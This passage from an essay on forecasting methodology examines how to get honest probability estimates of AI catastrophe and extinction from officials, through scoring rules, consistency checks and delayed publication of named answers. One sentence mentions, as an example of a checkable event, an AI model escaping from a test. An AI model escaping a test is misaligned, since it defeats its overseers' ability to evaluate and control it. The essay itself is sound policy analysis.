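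The rule gives much weaker incentives for honesty about rare events. An official who believes that a catastrophe is 1% likely but states 0.1% lowers her expected score by 0.009², or less than one ten-thousandth of a point. Any political advantage from stating the lower number would outweigh that loss, yet the tenfold difference in probability could easily decide whether a policy is worthwhile.

The rule fails completely for extinction, as ordinary bets do, because a score is worth something to her only if she survives to enjoy it. Her expected reward is then (1 − p) × (1 − r²), so she does best to state r = 0 whatever her credence p.

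An organiser could try paying forecasters first and collecting later, as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability r of human extinction receives 2r − r² now and must repay 2r if humanity survives. If she values later money as much as money now, she does best by stating her true credence. But impatience can distort her answer, as it can distort the bet. If a later dollar is worth only 80 cents to her now, she does best by stating 20% even if she is certain that humanity will survive.

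It is more practical to score officials on events that people will survive to check, such as whether a model will escape from a test next year. A good record on such questions is a reason to take an official's longer-term forecasts more seriously, though she might predict incidents well but misjudge their consequences. An organiser could also reward officials for predicting what other careful forecasters will say about extinction, but this rewards them for knowing the consensus, which may be wrong.

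### Is a stated probability just cheap talk?

An economist might object that asking officials directly abandons the reason for studying their choices. An official loses nothing by saying "1%", and she may choose the number to suit a decision she has already made for reasons she would rather not admit.

This objection is strong against a single number but weaker against a set of answers, because the answers constrain one another. If an official states a credence of 5% and a threshold of 2%, she can't consistently oppose the law. If she says that the law would achieve nothing because other countries would ignore it, we can ask whether she supports similar laws that other countries could also ignore. If she claims that 10 million deaths from AI wouldn't justify the cost, we can compare this with what she would spend to prevent as many deaths from a pandemic.

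People can be inconsistent without being dishonest, though. Kucharski found that people's comparisons between phrases sometimes conflicted with the numbers they had given for the same phrases, although they had no reason to lie. More than half of their estimates were multiples of 10, and rounding that coarsely could move an estimate across a 2% threshold.

Some apparent inconsistencies disappear when we ask about another factor. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% of whom said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Nearly all of that group left AI out of their two most important issues. They may not have meant what they said about extinction, or they may have thought that politicians could do nothing about it or that it was a long way off. Asking whether politicians could help prevent it, or how soon it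 might happen, would help to distinguish these explanations.

A careful liar can still pass a consistency test. An official might privately think a catastrophe is 15% likely but oppose a law because it would hurt a donor. If she states a credence of 1% and a threshold of 2% for supporting the law, her answers are consistent with her opposition. Staying consistent later is harder. If she also says that a certain incident would raise her credence to 5%, and the incident happens, she must support the law, explain why she was wrong about the incident, or reveal that her threshold was never 2%.

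Testing whether officials later act on their answers requires a record of who said what. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published only anonymous totals, which probably made their respondents more candid but prevents anyone outside the project from running this test. If officials answered in public, people could hold them to their answers, but the officials would have much more reason to say what suited them. A researcher could collect confidential answers now and publish them with names after ten years, as archives do with cabinet papers. This would make lying riskier for officials who care about their reputations, although the named answers would come too late for anyone who wants to know what a government believes today.
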